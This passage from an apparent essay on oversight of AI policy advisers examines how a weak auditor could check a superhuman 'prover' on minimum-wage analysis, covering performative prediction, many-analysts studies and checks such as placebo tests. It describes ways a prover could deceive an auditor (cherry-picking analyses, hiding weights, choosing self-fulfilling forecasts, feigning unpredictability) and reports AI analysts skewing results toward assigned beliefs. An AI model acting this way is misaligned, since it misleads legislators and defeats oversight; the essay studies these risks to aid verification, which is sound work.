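In a natural experiment, researchers look for a real event that makes the last term close to zero. David Card and Alan Krueger published a famous example in 1994. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania had not. They surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase and counted each part-time worker as half a worker:

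| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

New Jersey's restaurants gained about 2.75 workers on average relative to Pennsylvania's, but most of that gap comes from the decline in Pennsylvania. The gap measures the effect of the law only if New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost 2.16 workers without the minimum wage increase. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from restaurants in the two states and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Better records can show how many people the restaurants employed, but not how many they would have employed under the old wage.

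A superhuman prover has not seen the counterfactual New Jersey either, so this problem hinders both sides. But it hinders the verifier more, because the prover chooses the comparison and may have tried several others first.

Extending a trial's result to a whole nation adds further problems. The economist John Horton randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to job postings on an online labour market. Hiring fell only a little, but hours fell substantially, partly because employers who faced a minimum hired more productive workers, who finished sooner. A few employers can easily find such workers, but if every employer in a country had to pay more, they would all compete for them and there would be too few.

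Researchers can sometimes measure effects that a small trial misses. Bruno Crépon and his colleagues studied a programme that helped young French graduates find work. They randomised both the share of eligible job seekers who received help in each of 235 local labour markets and which people received it. In 2013 they reported that the people who got help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who did not. An ordinary trial would have counted some of the jobs taken from others as gains. Even this design could not measure effects on the whole country, such as changes in national prices, because there was no otherwise identical country without the programme to compare with France.

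### Employers who expect the law to last

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, unemployment may have been low in past years of high inflation. But if a government keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into their wages and prices, and the gain in employment may disappear.

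Something similar could happen with the minimum wage. Suppose a restaurant can buy a $30,000 ordering kiosk that would save it $10,000 a year at a higher minimum wage. If the owner expects inflation to wipe out the increase after two years, the kiosk saves $20,000 and is not worth buying. If a new law makes the minimum rise with other wages for ten years, the kiosk saves $100,000. Data from earlier, temporary increases would show no restaurants buying kiosks, however many restaurants researchers studied.

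This removes one of the auditor's easiest tests, which is to check whether a model can predict past data that the prover did not use to build it. A model could predict the effects of every earlier increase correctly and still be wrong about the new law. The prover has no data from the new law either, but it can model employers' decisions directly from their costs and expectations. The auditor would then have to judge assumptions about those expectations, which are much harder to check than employment figures.

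### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also change behaviour. Suppose an AI system forecasts that f percent of restaurant workers will be unemployed next year, and the government spends more on job programmes when the forecast is worse. If the actual rate turns out to be 10 − f/2, publishing 10 produces 5 percent unemployment, and publishing 5 produces 7.5 percent. The only forecast that comes true is the solution to

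f = 10 − f/2,

which is 10/1.5, or about 6.67 percent.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts. They assumed that the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. An unemployment rate, for example, must lie between 0 and 100 percent. The actual rate cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so if it responds without jumps, at least one forecast in that range must equal the rate that results.

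When an outcome changes abruptly once a forecast crosses some threshold, there can be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose the government starts an emergency programme whenever forecast unemployment is 8 percent or more, and that unemployment will be 5 percent with the programme and 10 percent without it. Any forecast of 8 percent or more then leads to 5 percent unemployment, and any lower forecast leads to 10 percent. Every published forecast is therefore wrong, even if the forecaster knows exactly what would happen after each one.

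Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target, and performatively stable if it fits the outcomes that follow when people act on it. They also found conditions under which repeatedly retraining a model on new data can reach a stable point. In the unemployment example, retraining from a forecast of 10 gives 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.875, and each error is half the previous one. If each extra point in the forecast lowered unemployment by two points instead of half a point, the errors would double each time and retraining would not settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, if the model is under suitable mathematical restraints and the data also contain a stable signal.

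An auditor cannot rely on stability alone when more than one forecast is stable. Suppose an AI system forecasts how many restaurant jobs a new minimum wage will eliminate. If it forecasts 2 percent, restaurants carry on as before and lose 2 percent of their jobs. If it forecasts 8 percent, banks stop lending to restaurants, owners rush to buy kiosks, and 8 percent of the jobs disappear. An adviser who opposes the law could publish 8 percent and be exactly right, but so could an honest one, so the auditor cannot use accuracy to tell them apart.

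Rewarding accuracy could even give the prover a reason to choose the outcome. Let L(q, f) be the expected loss, or penalty for error, of forecast q when the public has seen forecast f. A stable forecast f satisfies

L(f, f) ≤ L(q, f) for every q,

so no other forecast would fit the resulting world better. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* distinguishes this from performative optimality, which in the same notation requires

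L(f, f) ≤ L(q, q) for every q.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model never has a higher expected loss than a stable one. This is because an optimal forecaster also accounts for how predictable the world would be after each forecast. Suppose that after a forecast of 2 percent job losses, actual losses vary around 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that after a forecast of 8 percent, they vary around 8 percent with a standard deviation of half a point. The expected squared error is 1 for the first forecast and 0.25 for the second. A forecaster that minimized only this error would publish the second forecast and help to eliminate four times as many jobs.

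A forecast's influence on events is not always a fault. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people predict illness partly to prevent it, and distinguishes wanting accuracy from wanting a particular outcome. But a prover that understands how people will react has a large advantage over an auditor who sees only one forecast and its outcome. The auditor could ask for every forecast that would come true if announced, and have a second AI system look for any the prover left out. Legislators could then decide which outcome they want, though they would still have to trust a model of how people would react to forecasts that nobody has announced.

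### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same complete data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team that finished would be a co-author whatever it found, so nobody needed a striking result. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 16.9 percent were significantly positive, and slightly more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, making 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and in 12 the team concluded that the data could not test it.

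Breznau and colleagues recorded 166 decisions the analysts made, such as which countries to include, and tried to explain the results with the 107 most common. Those decisions explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates, and about 95 percent remained unexplained after the researchers also considered the analysts' expertise and beliefs. An auditor who read a list of a team's main choices would therefore have had little idea what the team found.

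In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) thought this was less alarming than it sounded. The teams had used several measures of immigration and six of policy support, so they were testing several hypotheses. Most estimates were close to zero, which agreed with an earlier published study, and much of the variation was within teams. Engzell also doubted that observational surveys could answer a causal question. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had not been looking for the best test of the hypothesis. Social scientists, they said, often face a similar set-up, with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable. Policy analysts are often in that position too.

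Researchers also disagree about whether the analysts' politics affected their results, and the answer seems to depend on how the data are analysed. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) replied in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the result depended on a coding error that had effectively removed 80 data points from four teams. A blog post about their comment, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that they found no significant link in 81 alternative analyses. Borjas and Breznau (2026) rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

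AI systems have made such experiments much cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts opposing beliefs about four questions, including the one about immigration. Each analyst ran 100 statistical models and chose one to report. On immigration, the reports tended to agree with the analysts' assigned beliefs. Reports from analysts with opposing beliefs still differed, though by less, when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Of the 160 reports, 86 percent passed a methodological review by another AI system. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of them, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 31.

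The analysts with opposing beliefs started with nearly identical results, which diverged over ten rounds of exploration. For instance, one with anti-immigration views took a negative result as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while one with pro-immigration views treated a very similar result as a reason to adjust for differences between countries. Such adjustments are often reasonable, so a reviewer who saw only the final report would have had no reason to object.

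Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question but did not find that a stated belief changed the estimates or conclusions. One possible reason is that their AI systems reported many models each, which left less room for picking one. However, when Claude Code was told to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while the estimates stayed nearly the same. Claude Code had mostly stopped applying a fixed rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. More recently, *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues with a mix of older and newer models and got similar results. It reports that 13 of 18 analysts with anti-immigration views found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views found significant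 positive ones.

Having an AI system review the work helps only partly. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, and an AI auditor with access to the full working record rejected a third of them. The auditor removed many of the worst attempts to search for a desired result, but the conclusions of the remaining analyses still depended on the instructions the analysts were given. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI analysts test six hypotheses about financial markets. Written reviews by other AI systems barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the analysts the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mainly because the analysts copied those reports, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

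This problem hurts the verifier much more than the prover. A prover that ran all 1,253 immigration models could truthfully report a significant result in either direction, and the verifier would see only the result the prover picked. An AI system could do the same with minimum-wage data for a few dollars.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Some outcomes may be unpredictable even for a superhuman prover. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020, Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave 160 teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent for the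 other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

This could mean that the outcomes were mostly unpredictable or that the models were bad. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Bias in a prediction comes from using the wrong kind of model, and variance comes from having too little data to fit it. Better methods and more data can reduce both, but noise remains even with a perfect model of the available information. Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013), in *Predictive Non-Equilibrium Social Science*, suspected that social scientists often mistake bias and variance for noise. In one of their examples, a more faithful model of the text of 6,000 emails was worse at recognising spam, because fitting the extra detail increased the variance. But their examples covered subjects such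 as spam and friendships in online networks, where researchers can look up the answers, so they provide little evidence about predicting a country's next ten years.

Later evidence on individual lives is mixed. In 2024, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues reported in-depth interviews with 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because important events never enter the data. The same year, Germans Savcisens and colleagues applied a model built like a language model to Danish population registers and predicted early death better than standard life tables and several other models. Better models and richer data therefore help predict some outcomes, but these studies do not show that most of the remaining error is avoidable.

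Individual luck matters much less to a national total. Suppose each of the 17 million workers affected by the $15 minimum wage had an independent chance of about 7.6 percent of losing a job. The expected loss would be CBO's 1.3 million, and luck would typically move the total by only about 1,100. The zero-to-3.7-million range that CBO gave in 2019 therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about things that affect many workers at once, such as how strongly employers respond. A superhuman prover might reduce some of that uncertainty, but probably not the part that depends on future recessions and inventions.

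If nobody can predict an outcome, the prover has no direct advantage over the auditor. But it might pretend that it can predict the outcome, or claim that an outcome is unpredictable when it knows otherwise. An auditor can use a record of many forecasts to expose false precision, but it is much harder to show that a forecaster who gave a wide range could have given a narrower one.

### No final test, and sometimes no fact

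In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that many social problems are "wicked", meaning that, unlike equations to be solved, they have no agreed definition and no point at which one can say the work is finished. A wicked problem has no final test because the consequences of a policy keep spreading, so someone has to decide when to stop counting them. For example, a minimum wage might look harmful after two years because restaurants have closed, good after ten because workers have moved to better jobs, and different again after thirty because their children stayed longer at school.

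This objection is stronger against a verdict such as "the law was a success" than against a specific prediction. If an AI system predicts that fewer than 90,000 teenagers in Ohio will work in restaurants in 2030, statisticians can check that in 2031. The auditor can insist on predictions like this one but then has to decide whether they cover what legislators care about.

People must also decide how much each consequence matters. Economists often use a discount rate to give future gains and losses less weight than present ones. Suppose a policy brings a benefit of 60 billion dollars now and a loss of 100 billion in ten years. At 3 percent a year, the loss counts as 100/1.03¹⁰, or about 74 billion, so the policy looks bad. At 7 percent, it counts as about 51 billion, so the policy looks good. Two analysts using these rates could agree on every consequence and still make opposite recommendations.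 Markets provide some evidence on how people trade present money against future money, but not on how much Congress should care about future workers who are still at school.

If there is no fact about which weights are right, a superhuman prover cannot know more about them than the legislator does. A weak verifier may therefore be at less of a disadvantage here than anywhere else in the analysis, as long as the weights are visible. A legislator can try different weights and see where the recommendation changes. But a prover can hide weights in technical choices, such as stopping the analysis after ten years, which gives everything later a weight of zero.

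### What can still be checked

Refuting a bad analysis is often much faster than confirming a good one. An auditor can run a placebo test, which applies the prover's method to a case where the answer should be zero. A higher minimum wage should have almost no direct effect on people who earn 40 dollars an hour. If the method finds that the increase eliminated many of their jobs, it is probably picking up something else, such as a local recession. Doruk Cengiz and his co-authors ran this test on high-wage jobs in their 2019 study of 138 state minimum-wage increases. A method that passes can still be wrong, because a bias could affect only low-wage workers, but a dishonest prover has to find a false argument that passes every such test.

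The auditor can also ask for a range that depends on weaker assumptions. Suppose that after a state raises its minimum wage, 80 of every 100 affected workers have jobs. Without the increase, the number could have been anywhere from 0 to 100, so the law's effect lies between 20 jobs lost and 80 gained, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. If both debaters agree that the number would have been within the range of similar states, say 79 to 84, the effect lies between four jobs lost and one gained. A legislator who would accept a loss of five can then decide without knowing which state is the best comparison.

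Another kind of range comes from running many reasonable analyses. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* lists established versions of this idea, including extreme bounds analysis in econometrics and using several models at once in climate science. Gao and Xiao made it cheap by having AI systems list the reasonable choices, discard invalid ones before seeing any results, and run the rest. They tried this on ten published studies, and each cost tens of dollars. For two of the studies, no valid analysis gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the published one.

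Miao and colleagues summarise such a range with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. If an AI system says that a higher minimum wage does not reduce employment, and only 2 in 100 plausible analyses give a result at least that favourable, the m-value is 0.02. A low m-value would help to expose a prover that had searched for a convenient result. The m-value would not catch an error shared by nearly all the analyses, and a correct analysis might look extreme if the others had missed something. Gao and Xiao found in an experiment that AI analysts explored a narrower range of methods than people did.

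A government can also create evidence by introducing a policy in stages. Suppose it draws lots to decide which 100 counties raise their minimum wage this year and which 100 wait until next year. If luck changes employment among affected workers by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, independently in each county, the comparison has a standard error of

4 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.57 points.

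In the earlier debate, Alice defended an elasticity of −0.27 and Bob one of −0.1. If the law raised affected workers' wages by an average of 10 percent, Alice would expect their employment to fall by 2.7 percent and Bob by 1 percent. Their predictions differ by three standard errors, so the trial would usually show whose was closer. Crépon's method of varying the share of people treated could help reveal effects on neighbouring counties and other workers.

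The auditor has less to establish in advance when a policy is easy to reverse. Congress could have allowed each of the six annual steps in CBO's 15-dollar option only if employment had not fallen by more than a set limit. Before each step, the auditor would mainly have to check a prediction about the following year, and a mistake would affect one step instead of six.

Reversing a law does not reverse everything it caused. Restaurants that have closed may not reopen, and those that bought kiosks will probably keep them. Rittel and Webber made the same point about motorways, which a city cannot easily undo after building them to see how they work. The possibility of reversal can also distort a trial. Owners who think Congress may cancel the next step have less reason to buy kiosks, so the trial could make a permanent increase look less harmful to employment than it would be.
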